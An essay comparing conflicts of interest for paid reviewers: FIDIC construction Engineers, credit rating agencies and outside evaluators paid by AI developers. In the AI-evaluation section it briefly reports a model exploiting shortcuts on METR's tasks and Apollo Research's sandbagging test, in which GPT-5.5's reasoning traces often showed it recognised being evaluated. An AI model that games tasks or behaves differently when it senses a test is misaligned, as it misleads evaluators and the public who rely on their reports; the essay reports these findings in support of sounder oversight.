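# Conflicts of Interest of Paid Independent Reviewers, from Construction Contracts to AI Evaluation

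## Who pays the reviewer, and how payment can affect judgment

A paid independent reviewer judges technical work for a fee from someone with a stake in the result. On a construction project, the building's owner pays an engineer to decide how much extra time the builder deserves. In the AI industry, outside organisations test new models for dangerous abilities, and the companies that built the models often pay for the tests. Other people rely on these judgments and expect them to be impartial, even though an interested party chose the reviewer and pays the fee.

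Owners and builders have worked under this arrangement for generations, and they have appeals and a body of case law to rely on. In AI, the arrangement is a few years old, and lawmakers have begun to write it into statute. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes US laws and bills under which private bodies, called independent verification organizations, would certify AI companies against safety goals. The companies would typically select and pay their own certifiers.

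### One claim on a building site

In a construction contract, the employer commissions and pays for the works, and the contractor carries them out. On large international projects, they often sign a standard form from FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers. Under most of these forms, the employer appoints an Engineer to run the contract, which includes inspecting the work, issuing instructions and certifying payments. FIDIC (2023), in slides for a training workshop, describes the Engineer as partly the employer's agent and partly a "semi-independent professional". The semi-independent role matters when the employer and contractor disagree about a claim.

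Suppose the drawings for a foundation reach the site a month late, and the contractor claims 30 extra days and payment for them. A contractor who finishes late normally owes the employer a set sum for each day of delay, so the extension would save the contractor 30 days of damages. The payment would cover the cranes, cabins and staff that stay on site for another month. The employer would lose whatever the contractor gained from either part of the claim.

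Fenwick Elliott's *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure*, a guide from a London construction law firm, gives the timetable under the current editions. The contractor has 28 days to give notice of a claim. The Engineer then has 42 days to bring the two sides to an agreement and, failing that, another 42 to decide the claim in a determination. The employer chooses and pays the Engineer and can end the appointment. Under the 1999 edition, the employer need not give reasons for replacing the Engineer, as Howard Kennedy's *The Employer's Agent* points out, and the Engineer may be one of the employer's salaried staff. The contractor can only raise a reasonable objection to the new person. According to Fenwick Elliott's *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions*, the claim counts as rejected if the Engineer lets the deadline pass, so the employer benefits when the Engineer does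 nothing.

If the Engineer allows 12 of the 30 days, either side can give notice of dissatisfaction within 28 days. If neither does, the 12 days become final. In this example, the contractor gives notice and takes the dispute to a dispute board of one or three neutral people. The parties appoint the board jointly and normally each pay half its fees. If they cannot agree on a member, the president of FIDIC or a delegate appoints one. Neither party can dismiss a member alone. A party that doubts a member's independence has to bring a challenge, which the International Chamber of Commerce decides under the 2017 editions (ICC, 2018). The board has 84 days to decide the dispute, and its decision binds both sides at once, even if one of them objects. In some countries, such as the United Kingdom, a statute also lets either party take a dispute to a single adjudicator, chosen by the parties or nominated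 by a professional body. The adjudicator decides quickly, and that decision also binds both sides until a court or arbitrator changes it.

A party that still disagrees gives a second notice, waits 28 days to allow time for a settlement, and then goes to arbitration. Under FIDIC's forms, the case goes to the ICC by default. If there are three arbitrators, each party nominates one. The parties pay equal shares of the costs in advance to the ICC, which sets the arbitrators' fees and decides whether to remove an arbitrator.

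So the employer has strong influence over the decider at the first step but little by the second. The first step still matters a lot, because the Engineer's figure binds both sides until somebody revises it. If every period runs its full length, arbitration cannot open until 252 days after the Engineer starts work on the claim, not counting the time needed to write the papers. A contractor short of cash may well settle for 12 days rather than wait.

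### What an AI evaluator does

A developer is a company that builds and trains AI models. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests those models or examines the developer's safety practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" for all of this work, which can mean measuring what a model does or checking whether a developer's claim is true. They keep "audit" for a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance, and they judged that audits in this full sense did not yet exist for leading developers at the end of 2025.

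An engagement starts with a contract and a confidentiality agreement. The developer then gives the evaluator access, usually to an early version of a model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of work: evaluators run tests of their own design, evaluators review the developer's methods and results, or specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their own field. For a test, the evaluator chooses the tasks and a "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps. After the runs, the evaluator checks for spoiled results and writes a report. The developer often publishes a summary in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

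The numbers in such a report depend on a good deal of judgment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR, a non-profit evaluator that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on simulated cyberattacks tenfold, and performance improved by up to 59%. Someone has to decide which successes count and how large a budget to allow, much as the Engineer has to decide how many of the 30 days the late drawings caused. If payment affects judgment, it most likely does so in decisions like these, where several answers are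 defensible.

### Structural conflicts, personal conflicts and corruption

A structural conflict of interest arises from how a reviewer is chosen, paid or kept on, whatever the reviewer's character. A personal conflict arises from one individual's circumstances, such as when the Engineer's sister owns the contractor's main rival or an evaluator holds shares in the developer. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the conflict would remain if someone else held the post. Replacing the Engineer would remove the conflict created by the sister's company, but the employer would have the same power to hire and dismiss the new Engineer.

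Corruption differs from a structural conflict of interest because it requires a bargain, in which the reviewer gives a favourable decision in return for a bribe or a promise. A structural conflict can exist without any bargain or dishonesty, and it may never change a decision. Whether it does, and by how much, is an empirical question that nobody can settle by citing the reviewer's integrity or the source of the fee.

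The 30-day claim involves two structural conflicts. Lumbwe observes in *The Elephant in the Room* that the Engineer is the employer's agent and often also the designer of the works. If the late drawings came from the Engineer's own office, granting the claim means admitting a mistake to the client.

In AI, outside evaluation is a remedy for a structural conflict. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, identify conflicts of interest as a key problem when companies assess their own models. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on a developer's safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Outside evaluators do not answer to the same managers, but if the developer hires and pays them, some of that pressure can return. They can also have personal conflicts, since many of the people who understand these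 models best own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake they hold.

### Six links between payer and judgment

A payer can influence a reviewer in at least six ways: by choosing the reviewer, setting the fee, deciding whether to renew the contract, offering other business, controlling access to evidence, and controlling publication. A remedy for one may not address the others. The claim that whoever pays gets the answer they want is too crude to test because it doesn't distinguish between them.

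An employer can influence determinations through selection alone, without pressuring anyone. Some honest Engineers judge delay claims strictly and others generously, so an employer who remembers which are strict and hires them again will get strict determinations from people who have never slanted one. Developers could choose evaluators in the same way, though their choice is limited for now. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an industry body of AI developers, notes that few organisations can do this work to the standard it requires.

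The obvious danger is a fee that depends on the result, and OpenAI says it never makes payment to its assessors contingent on their findings. The size of the fee also matters. If reviewers compete on price, the winning bid may be too low to pay for a careful week with the site diaries or a second round of tests.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still believe that future work or continued access requires favourable findings. Rules in other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist evaluator could hardly stay below that threshold, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it may have to be higher for AI evaluators.

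The payer may also buy other things from the reviewer. An engineering firm that settles claims on a road project may hope to design a bridge for the same authority later. An AI evaluator may also sell the developer consulting or training data. The reviewer then has more to lose than the review fee, and the people who manage the larger account may be the reviewer's own bosses.

Construction and AI reviewers differ in their access to evidence. In construction, the contractor holds many of the records that bear on a delay claim, and the Engineer has a contractual right to inspect them and order more. The payer is not the only party that may have something to hide. In an AI evaluation, the payer holds nearly all the evidence. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if a high score might block its release. The model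 answered correctly. But OpenAI had also shared the model's reasoning traces, and in 52% of the samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated, compared with none in the comparison runs. Without the traces, even an honest evaluator would have reported only the reassuring result.

Control over publication can also affect a reviewer's judgment. The Engineer sends each determination, with reasons, to both parties, so the employer cannot withhold it. An AI evaluator's contract, however, may require the developer's written approval before anything is published. OpenAI, which has published excerpts from such terms, says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the approval requirement also lets a developer block publication for other reasons, and an evaluator who expects a dispute over a paragraph may leave it out of the draft.

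### Firewalls, fixed fees and rotation

A firewall is a rule or organisational barrier that keeps the payer, or the reviewer's own sales staff, from influencing the judgment. It is mainly meant to keep the reviewer's other business with the developer from affecting the review, so the people who test the model do not sell to the developer, and their pay does not depend on those who do. A firewall can also limit the developer's influence over publication, if the contract lets the developer check the report only for trade secrets and errors of fact, but it cannot stop reviewers from knowing who the client is.

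With a fixed fee, a tariff, regulator or contract sets the price in advance, and the price depends neither on the finding nor on bidding between reviewers. A promise not to pay by result would still let reviewers compete on price, but a fixed fee prevents this too. It doesn't remove the reviewer's incentive to please whoever decides on renewal, and a generous fixed fee strengthens that incentive by making the next engagement more valuable.

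Rotation replaces the reviewing person or firm after a set time or number of engagements. It is meant to give reviewers less reason to please the client, since their term will end anyway. But if the payer still picks the successor, rotation does not reduce its influence over who does the review. If only the individual rotates, the firm still has an interest in keeping the client.

None of the three gives a reviewer a document that the payer has decided to withhold. For AI evaluators that is a serious gap.

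### Harshness in one field, leniency in the other

The employer pays the Engineer who reviews the contractor's claim. If the fee affects the Engineer's judgment, we would expect it to make the Engineer harsher, for example by allowing 12 days where a neutral person would have allowed 20. An AI evaluator is paid by the party under review, so the worry is leniency. Both effects would be a bias towards the payer, so evidence that payment makes Engineers harsher would be a reason to expect it to make evaluators more lenient.

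The pressure on paid reviewers to be lenient may not be equally strong everywhere. A developer has good reason to want bad news early and in private, while there is still time to fix the model. When outside reviewers criticised OpenAI's worst-case tests of its gpt-oss models, the company changed the tests. The pressure is probably stronger on what the evaluator publishes, or on a finding that would delay a release.

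The larger difference is who can object. The contractor receives the determination, knows the site, has the records and stands to gain from a challenge, which it can take to a dispute board that has no special obligation to the employer. The employer can challenge a generous determination in the same way. In an AI evaluation, much of the risk falls on users and members of the public, who are not parties to the engagement, may never see the full report and usually have no body to appeal to. A developer that thinks a finding is too severe will say so before publication, but a finding that is too mild suits both the developer and the reviewer, the only parties who have read it. Engineers' mistakes therefore lead to notices, board decisions and awards that researchers can count, while an AI report that is too mild may produce no such record before the model does harm, or even afterwards.

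## Economic models of a reviewer paid by an interested party

A reviewer who finds something the client will dislike can report it and perhaps lose the client, or soften it and hope that nobody finds out. Economists have modelled this choice mostly for credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, partly because photocopiers let investors read the rating books for free (Jeon and Lovo, 2013, *Credit rating industry*). Being paid by issuers gives the agencies a reason to rate bonds too favourably. The agencies reply that they would lose their reputation if they gave a false rating, and that their reputation is worth more to them than any one fee. That may be true, but it depends on the size of the fee and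 the value of the reputation they would be risking.

### A condition with four terms

The condition below is an illustration, simpler than any of the published models. A reviewer who cares only about money reports an unwelcome finding when

q × L ≥ p × V

On the left, q is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is the reviewer's loss if that happens. On the right, p is the extra chance of losing the client after an honest adverse report, and V is the value of keeping the client.

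A hypothetical testing firm has 20 clients, each worth $2 million in future profit. An honest adverse report makes the client 25 percentage points more likely to leave, so it costs the firm $500,000 on average. A false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would lose the firm a fifth of its $40 million in future profit, or $8 million. The expected cost of a false report is therefore $400,000, so the firm softens its finding. It would report honestly if the chance of exposure were 6.25% or more.

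Each row below starts again from these figures and applies one remedy. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Remedy | What changes | q × L | p × V | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $400,000 | $500,000 | All four terms |
| Fixed fee, with profits up by half | V rises to $3 million, L to $12 million | $600,000 | $750,000 | q, p |
| Rotation, one engagement left | V falls to $0.5 million | $400,000 | $125,000 | q, L, p |
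| Assignment by a third party | p falls to 2% | $400,000 | $40,000 | q, L, V |
| Back-checks | q rises to 20% | $1,600,000 | $500,000 | L, p, V |
| Firewall | V falls to $0.8 million for the testers | $400,000 | $200,000 | q, L, p |

The fixed fee makes no difference to the decision here, because a tariff that makes every client more valuable raises both sides in proportion. A fixed fee matters more where payment would otherwise depend on the result, because it removes any bonus for a clean report, which would be an extra term on the right-hand side. It also stops a client from punishing an honest reviewer by bargaining down next year's price. The level of the fee can still matter for bribery, because a reviewer who earns little from honest work has little to lose by taking a bribe. Jeon and Lovo cite Strausz (2005), in which competition pushes fees down and makes a rater easier to capture.

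Rotation works best near the end of a term, because in the first year of a long appointment most of V is still at stake. The calculation also assumes that the next client doesn't know or care how the reviewer treated the last one. If clients do know and care, a reviewer that reports honestly can lose work from companies it has never reviewed.

Assignment by a third party cuts p to 2%, because the client can no longer take its business elsewhere but may still complain to the assigning body. That body can also unintentionally reduce L. If it assigns work at random, a reviewer caught in a false report keeps getting engagements. Suppose L falls to $500,000. Then q × L is only $25,000, less than the $40,000 on the other side of the comparison, and the firm softens its findings again. Jeon and Lovo therefore want the assignment rules to reward accuracy and give new raters a chance to build a record.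 The US Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 outlined an assigning board for some ratings, with the issuers still paying.

Back-checks have the largest effect in the table, but they only work if a second team can repeat the measurement. For example, a laboratory can take another core from a concrete slab. But if two evaluators disagree about which of a model's successes should count, the second opinion doesn't prove the first was false.

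To illustrate the firewall, the example assumes that $1.2 million of the client's $2 million comes from consulting. If the testers' pay and promotion don't depend on the consulting, V is only $0.8 million for them. It is still $2 million for the firm's owners, so the firewall works only as well as it protects the testers from the owners.

### When there are only a few clients

In the example, L is a share of the firm's whole business, so it grows with the number of clients. Call the share s and the number of equally valuable clients n. Then L = s × n × V, and V cancels from both sides:

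q × s × n ≥ p

With q at 5%, s at 20% and p at 25%, the firm needs at least 25 clients for an honest report to be more profitable than a softened one, but it has only four. Even if exposure would destroy the firm, the expected loss would be 5% of $8 million, or $400,000, and softening the report would still be more profitable. To change that without changing p, somebody would have to raise the chance of exposure.

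Rating agencies worked in a similarly concentrated market before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites a sample of subprime mortgage securities in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. In its model, a rater is more prone to inflate the ratings of an issuer that brings larger deals or repeat business.

Repeat clients can also learn things about a reviewer that the public can't. An issuer often knows the quality of its own bonds, so it can tell when a rating is too high. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, uses this to model a rater with two reputations. Issuers can come to know the rater as lenient while investors still believe it is strict. A few large clients who return every year seem well placed to learn that a rater is lenient.

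A shortage of reviewers has the opposite effect. If reviewers are as scarce as clients, a client who dislikes a report may have nowhere else to go, so p is small. Clients and reviewers are both scarce in AI, so it isn't obvious which effect is stronger. New reviewers entering the market would raise p.

### When reputation keeps a rater honest

The simple condition takes L as given. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, derive L from what investors believe. They model a single rater, which may be one of two types. A committed rater always tells the truth. An opportunistic rater publishes whatever brings the most profit over time. Investors can't see the rater's type, so they judge it from the rater's record. The rater's reputation is the probability investors put on the committed type. A project with a low rating doesn't go ahead and earns the rater no fee. The fee for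 a high rating rises with reputation.

Mathis and colleagues find that reputation disciplines the opportunistic rater only if a large enough fraction of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the rater is too lax with positive probability, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors' trust makes a high rating valuable to the issuer, so the rater can charge most for a false one when investors trust it most. Bolton and colleagues describe the outcome as a cycle in which a rater builds its reputation with accurate ratings and later profits from that reputation by inflating them.

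Income from elsewhere raises L in the condition, while consulting for the client under review raises V, so a reviewer's other business can help or hurt depending on who pays for it. A large testing company with a small AI practice has more to lose from a scandal than a specialist evaluator whose income comes from three developers. Mathis and colleagues favour a "platform-pays" system, in which the issuer pays a central platform and the platform hires the rater.

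Other models show how fragile the discipline is. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro let the value of a reputation change with fee income, default rates and the market for analysts, so the same rater can have good reason to be careful one year and less reason the next. The chance of exposure also differs between products. *Believe Only What You See*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats ratings of ordinary bonds as verifiable and ratings of structured products (securities built from pools of loans) as effectively unverifiable. Structured products were newer and more complex, had no long record of performance, and came with less public information about the underlying assets. Evaluations of new AI models share most of these features.

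A reviewer may also have no way to prove that an honest warning was right. In Jeon and Lovo's model, a new rater must overtake an established rater's reputation before a deadline. If the new rater gives a project a bad rating, the project never goes ahead, so nobody learns whether the rating was correct and the rater gains no credit. Investors in the model can't believe that the new rater will rate truthfully. An evaluator whose finding stops a release could have the same problem.

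Even a concern for accuracy can distort a report. Jeon and Lovo summarise a model by Mariano in which the rater wants to look well informed but isn't sure of its own evidence. When almost everyone expects a project to succeed, the rater ignores its private doubts and predicts success.

A harsh review does not show that the reviewer is independent. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) study unsolicited credit ratings, which an agency publishes without a request from the issuer. In their model, unfavourable unsolicited ratings improve the agency's reputation, because investors see them as a sign that it resists inflating ratings. They also let the agency charge issuers more, because issuers see that they may be rated unfavourably if they refuse to buy a rating.

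### Shopping for a favourable rating

Bolton and colleagues combine the fee and the client's choice of what to publish in one model. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones ever default. The rater announces its fee, receives a private signal of the investment's quality that is right more often than not, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, so the rater earns nothing from a bad rating, which no issuer would pay for. Some investors understand all this, while others, called trusting in the model, take every published rating at face value.

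Bolton and colleagues' central condition resembles the one above. The rater inflates whenever its fee exceeds the future profits it expects to lose if its reputation suffers. To illustrate their formula with invented numbers, suppose the rater's signals are right 80% of the time and a bad investment defaults 25% of the time. A false rating then leads to exposure with probability 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, so the rater's future profits must be worth at least five times the fee to keep it honest. Inflation becomes more likely when more investors are trusting, because issuers will pay more for a good rating, and in a boom, because defaults are rarer. The model also assumes that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which Bolton and colleagues admit is somewhat extreme. If investors can't, the chance of exposure in this example is lower than 20%.

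Adding a second rater gives investors more information in principle, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a favorable rating. Suppose two honest raters each judge a bad investment correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. One rater alone would wrongly approve it 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the two approves it is 36%, and the issuer can publish that rating and withhold the other. In the model, two truthful raters therefore serve the market worse than one truthful rater, though still better than a single rater that inflates. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also finds that raters are more prone to inflate under competition than under monopoly.

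In Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model, as Jeon and Lovo explain it, every rating agency reports what it believes, but the issuer sees the ratings privately and publishes only the most favourable. The published ratings are too high even though no rater has lied. The bias is larger for complex products, because honest opinions about them differ more. If three honest estimates are normally distributed around the right score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest is about 0.85 points too high on average. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the highest is about 3.4 points too high. Readers who knew how many estimates there were could correct for this, but the naive investors in the model don't. An AI developer that commissions three evaluators and can withhold any report can also publish only the most favourable one.

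The condition q × L ≥ p × V doesn't capture this kind of shopping, because every reviewer in it is already honest. Bolton and colleagues recommend combining two changes. Issuers would pay before the rater reaches a view, which removes the reward for inflating, and every rating they pay for would be published, so issuers couldn't hide the bad ones. In their model, the combination works as well as the raters' information allows. They caution that a rater who has already been paid may not work carefully, and that a client who returns often can still reward leniency with later business. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, focus on rater effort that nobody else can observe, and find that the best way to pay the rater depends on who orders the rating.

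### Where the models stop fitting

In all these models, the payer wants a good grade and an outside public relies on that grade. An Engineer instead decides between two parties, so the finding the employer doesn't want is one that is generous to the contractor, such as 20 days of extra time when the employer hoped for 12. The condition can still apply here, but its terms mean something different.

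The chance of exposure, q, now depends on the size of the distortion and on whether the contractor has the money and patience to challenge the determination, rather than on a default years later. Ratings in these models are either good or bad, so the models leave out small distortions, which may be the safest for the Engineer. For example, an Engineer can allow 18 days instead of 20, and a dispute board would struggle to call that false.

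It is also less clear who would impose L. In the rating models, investors punish a dishonest rater by ignoring it, and issuers then have no reason to pay for its ratings. Contractors don't hire Engineers, but they could add a margin to their bids when they see a notoriously harsh one. That would pass some of the cost to the employer, who might accept it or never notice. Shopping is also harder, because the employer can't collect three determinations of one claim and issue the lowest. It has to choose an Engineer based on past decisions, usually before the claim exists.

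The models also mostly leave out who decides what the reviewer examines. An exception is *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026), in which the payer affects the design of the rating. Ratings that investors pay for reveal as much as possible about the firm's underlying value, while ratings that firms pay for mix this with signals of how hard the firm's insiders are working. A payer could similarly shape an AI evaluation by choosing which questions to pay for, even if every answer in the report were true.

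The opportunistic reviewer in these models knows what an honest report would contain and calculates whether to publish it. A reviewer may instead sincerely interpret doubtful evidence in the client's favour, a bias that experimenters have looked for in paid reviewers. A larger penalty for lying would not deter someone who doesn't think they are lying, though a back-check could still catch the error.

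## What construction contracts and courts require of the Engineer

Construction contracts deal with the Engineer's conflict of interest mainly by requiring the Engineer to decide claims fairly, even though the employer still chooses and pays the Engineer. Since the 1850s, drafters have reworded this duty several times, and judges have worked out what it demands and who can sue over a breach. Contracts and judgments are good evidence of what the industry tried and feared, but not of how Engineers ordinarily behave, because there is no judgment when a contractor accepts 12 days instead of 20 or when an Engineer allows the full 20.

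### From the company's engineer to the fair certifier

In March 1836, William Ranger won a contract to build a bridge in Bristol for the Great Western Railway. Under the contract, the company's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, decided questions that arose during the works. Ranger fell behind, and in 1838 the company seized his plant and took over the works. He sued, complaining among other things that Brunel held shares in the company, which Ranger had not known when he signed.

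The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, rejected this complaint in *Ranger v Great Western Railway* (1854). Two years earlier, in *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, it had set aside a decree of the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had brought the case. Lord Cranworth accepted that rule for judges but did not regard Brunel as a judge. The contract reserved the decisions to the company, which had to act through someone and did so through Brunel, and it never promised Ranger an impartial outsider. On this view, a contractor who accepts the decisions of the employer's engineer has accepted the employer's own decisions, so the shares made no difference.

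Later courts expected more. In *Hickman v Roberts* (1913), an architect withheld certificates, the documents that fix what an owner has to pay, because the owners had told him to. He wrote to the builders that he could not certify against his clients' instructions, whatever he thought himself. ICLR's *Hickman & Co v Roberts*, the law reporters' entry for the case, lists "collusion" among its subjects, though nobody had paid a bribe. The Law Lords decided that the owners could not rely on the missing certificate, so the builders could claim their money without it.

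An honest mistake by the architect has a different result. isurv's *Lubenham Fidelities & Investment Co Ltd v South Pembrokeshire District Council*, a case note for surveyors, describes a 1986 appeal over certificates with deductions that everyone agreed were wrong. The Court of Appeal held that the contractor still could not stop work over money the architect had not certified. A wrong certificate binds until someone changes it, and the contractor goes without the money in the meantime. The same is true of a biased certificate if the contractor can't prove that the owner interfered.

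Lord Reid gave the best-known statement of the duty in the House of Lords case *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974). He said that an architect must follow the client's instructions on many matters, even when they seem mistaken. But on others, such as whether to grant extra time or whether work is defective, the architect must form an independent opinion and be fair to both client and contractor. The client and contractor sign their contract expecting this, so Lord Reid read the duty into the client's contract with the architect as well. English courts apply the same principle to engineers.

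### Three editions of the Red Book

The Red Book is FIDIC's standard contract for works that the employer designs. Clause 2.6 of the 1987 edition required the Engineer to act "impartially" when exercising any discretion that might affect either side's rights. Under clause 67, a party that disputed one of the Engineer's decisions had to refer the dispute back to the Engineer, who had 84 days to decide it before either party could start arbitration. Engineers therefore reviewed their own decisions, including decisions about delays that their own drawings had caused.

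In the 1990s, FIDIC moved this second decision to dispute boards and left the first with the Engineer. It introduced a board in its 1995 form for design-and-build projects, offered one as an option for the Red Book in a 1996 supplement, and made boards the standard procedure in clause 20 of the 1999 edition.

The 1999 edition also dropped the impartiality clause. Clause 3.1 treats the Engineer as acting for the employer, and Nisja points out in *The Engineer in International Construction* that clause 1.1.2.6 counts the Engineer among the "Employer's Personnel". Yet clause 3.5 still requires the Engineer to consult both sides and, if they can't agree, to make "a fair determination". Hamish Lal, an arbitration lawyer, notes that 25 clauses typically call for such a determination. A client asked Lal why the contract didn't send these questions straight to an outside decision-maker.

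Lawyers have read the 1999 wording in opposite ways. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that a contractor asked the Budapest Court of Appeal to invalidate the Engineer's appointment because the employer owned the Engineer's whole company. The court refused because the contract didn't require an independent Engineer and, in the court's view, left decisions between the parties to the dispute board. In another case, the same court held that the president of a dispute board had to disclose a personal and business relationship with the employer, even if the contractor already knew of it. The two rulings make much the same distinction as *Ranger* and *Dimes*. But the first understates the Engineer's role, since clause 3.5 obliges both sides to comply with the Engineer's determinations until they are revised.

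*FIDIC contract engineer must be impartial*, a Polish law firm's commentary published in *In Principle*, takes the other view. It argues that under clause 3.5 the Engineer owes both parties a duty to stay independent and act in good faith, and it warns employers never to use one of their own employees as Engineer. As a lawyer's argument, it has less authority than the Hungarian rulings.

The 2017 edition has an explicit standard again. Under clause 3.7, the Engineer must act "neutrally" when helping the parties to agree or making a determination, and does not act for the employer while doing so. According to FIDIC's guidance, quoted in Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books*, a neutral Engineer "treats both Parties even-handedly, in a fair minded and unbiased manner". That sounds a lot like impartiality, but Fenwick Elliott explains that the drafters avoided "impartially" and "independently"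 because those words had caused trouble in civil law countries, where codes rather than past judgments are the main source of law. Howard Kennedy is not sure that the new word will avoid that trouble.

The new word covers fewer decisions than the old one. King and McManus (2021) point out in *The role of the Engineer in FIDIC 2017 contracts* that it applies to determinations but not to payment certificates. A contractor who thinks a certificate is too low can eventually raise the matter under clause 3.7, but must do without the money until then.

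The Engineer's determinations matter more under the 2017 edition. The 1999 edition set no deadline for objecting to one, so a contractor could wait until near the end of the job to dispute a low figure. The 2017 edition prevents this by requiring objections within 28 days. A party that objects then has another 42 days to take the dispute to the board, or the objection lapses.

| | 1987 | 1999 | 2017 |
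|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for claims | "Impartially" (2.6) | "Fair determination" (3.5) | "Neutrally" (3.7) |
| Can the contract require the employer's approval first? | Yes, for listed powers (2.1) | Yes, for listed powers (3.1) | Not for determinations (3.2) |
| Deadline for objecting to the first decision | None | None | 28 days (3.7.5) |
| Who decides next | The Engineer again (67) | Dispute board (20.4) | Dispute board (21.4) |

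### The no-consent rule

Under the two older editions, an employer could list powers that the Engineer might use only with the employer's approval. If the list included extensions of time, an Engineer who had decided on a 20-day extension could not issue the decision until the employer agreed. Under Clause 3.2 of the 2017 edition, the Engineer doesn't need the employer's approval to make a determination. The employer can still require approval for other powers, but once the Engineer uses one, the contract treats the approval as given, so the contractor doesn't have to check whether the employer agreed.

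Under the no-consent rule, the employer can no longer veto the Engineer's determination, but the rule protects only that decision. Two smaller rules support it. The first bars the Engineer from delegating a determination to an assistant. The second covers consultation. The Engineer may consult the employer and the contractor separately, so the employer can still argue its case in private, but the Engineer must give both parties a record of the consultation unless they agree otherwise.

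The employer keeps its other influence, including the power to replace the Engineer under clause 3.6 or hire somebody else for the next project. The rule therefore does little to reduce the Engineer's chance of losing the client or the value of keeping that client. Its main practical benefit may be that it makes interference easier to prove, because an Engineer who delays a determination to wait for the employer's approval can no longer cite a clause that allows it.

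The parties can also amend the clause. Fenwick Elliott says that putting a consent requirement back would arguably breach FIDIC's Golden Principles, five rules for adapting its forms. But the principles are guidance, and an employer with enough bargaining power can ignore them.

### The project manager under the NEC contracts

The New Engineering Contract, or NEC, is a British family of standard forms in which a project manager does much of the Engineer's work. The project manager assesses what the contractor is due (clause 50), certifies payments (clause 51), and prices changes and other events that entitle the contractor to more if the two sides have not agreed on a quotation (clause 64). The forms have no equivalent of FIDIC's requirement to act "neutrally". Core clause 10.1, quoted in isurv's *Costain v Bechtel*, calls for the employer, contractor and project manager to act "in the spirit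 of mutual trust and co-operation".

In 2005, a dispute over the rebuilding of St Pancras Station in London tested whether a project manager also had to be impartial. Under an amended NEC form, a consortium that included Costain received its actual costs plus a fee, less any costs that the project manager disallowed. The project manager was another consortium, whose dominant member was Bechtel. Bechtel stood to gain if the wider rail project came in under its target cost and to lose if it went over. In February, the project manager certified work worth about £264.2 million and disallowed about £1.4 million. In the next certificate, on 8 April, the disallowed costs came to £5.8 million. A week later, a Bechtel executive told staff that the company needed costs to come down. One of them recalled an instruction to "aggressively disallow costs where we could".

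The contractor asked for an injunction. Jackson, in *Costain Limited v Bechtel Limited*, found no evidence that the executive wanted staff to reject sums they knew to be due. But he had told them to act in the employer's interests rather than impartially, and Bechtel's lawyers did not deny it. They said that the contract allowed this, and gave four reasons:

- The payment rules were so detailed that they left no room for a general duty of impartiality. Jackson replied that the project manager still had to use judgment in places, and that a contract which resolved every doubt in the employer's favour would be most unusual.
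- An unhappy contractor could go to an adjudicator, who had to be impartial. But that was equally true of older contracts, and a biased first decision followed by an unbiased second one would only lead to a string of expensive adjudications.
- A project manager, unlike an architect, is there to guard the client's interests. Jackson accepted this for tasks such as choosing between two quotations, but not for deciding what the contractor should be paid.
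- The contract excluded terms implied by custom. Any duty of fairness, Jackson said, came from the general law and not from custom.

Despite these answers, he did not settle the point, because the application was interim and the employer was not a party to it. He held only that the duty was, at the very least, properly arguable. He refused the injunction because the contract had its own procedure for disputes and damages would cover any loss. A commentary in Building, a trade magazine, nevertheless took his reasoning to apply to the whole NEC family of contracts.

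The case is at most suggestive evidence of how Engineers behave. Disallowed costs had quadrupled before the meeting. Some of the deductions later proved wrong, but Jackson did not examine why. Bechtel's income also depended partly on the project's costs, so an Engineer on an ordinary fee has less reason to behave this way.

### When the employer takes over the job

In August 2005, the London developer St James Homes and its construction manager, Mace, stopped working together, and St James announced that it would take over the role itself. The construction manager decided how much time and money the trade contractors should get. Scheldebouw, a Dutch trade contractor installing cladding on three of the buildings, objected. St James replied that it had no obligation to be impartial and that Mace hadn't had one either.

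In *Scheldebouw BV v St James Homes (Grosvenor Dock) Ltd* (2006), Mr Justice Jackson said that a decision-maker under a building contract is generally not independent of the employer. He said the decision-maker must still use professional skill and best endeavours to reach the right decision, rather than the one that suits the employer.

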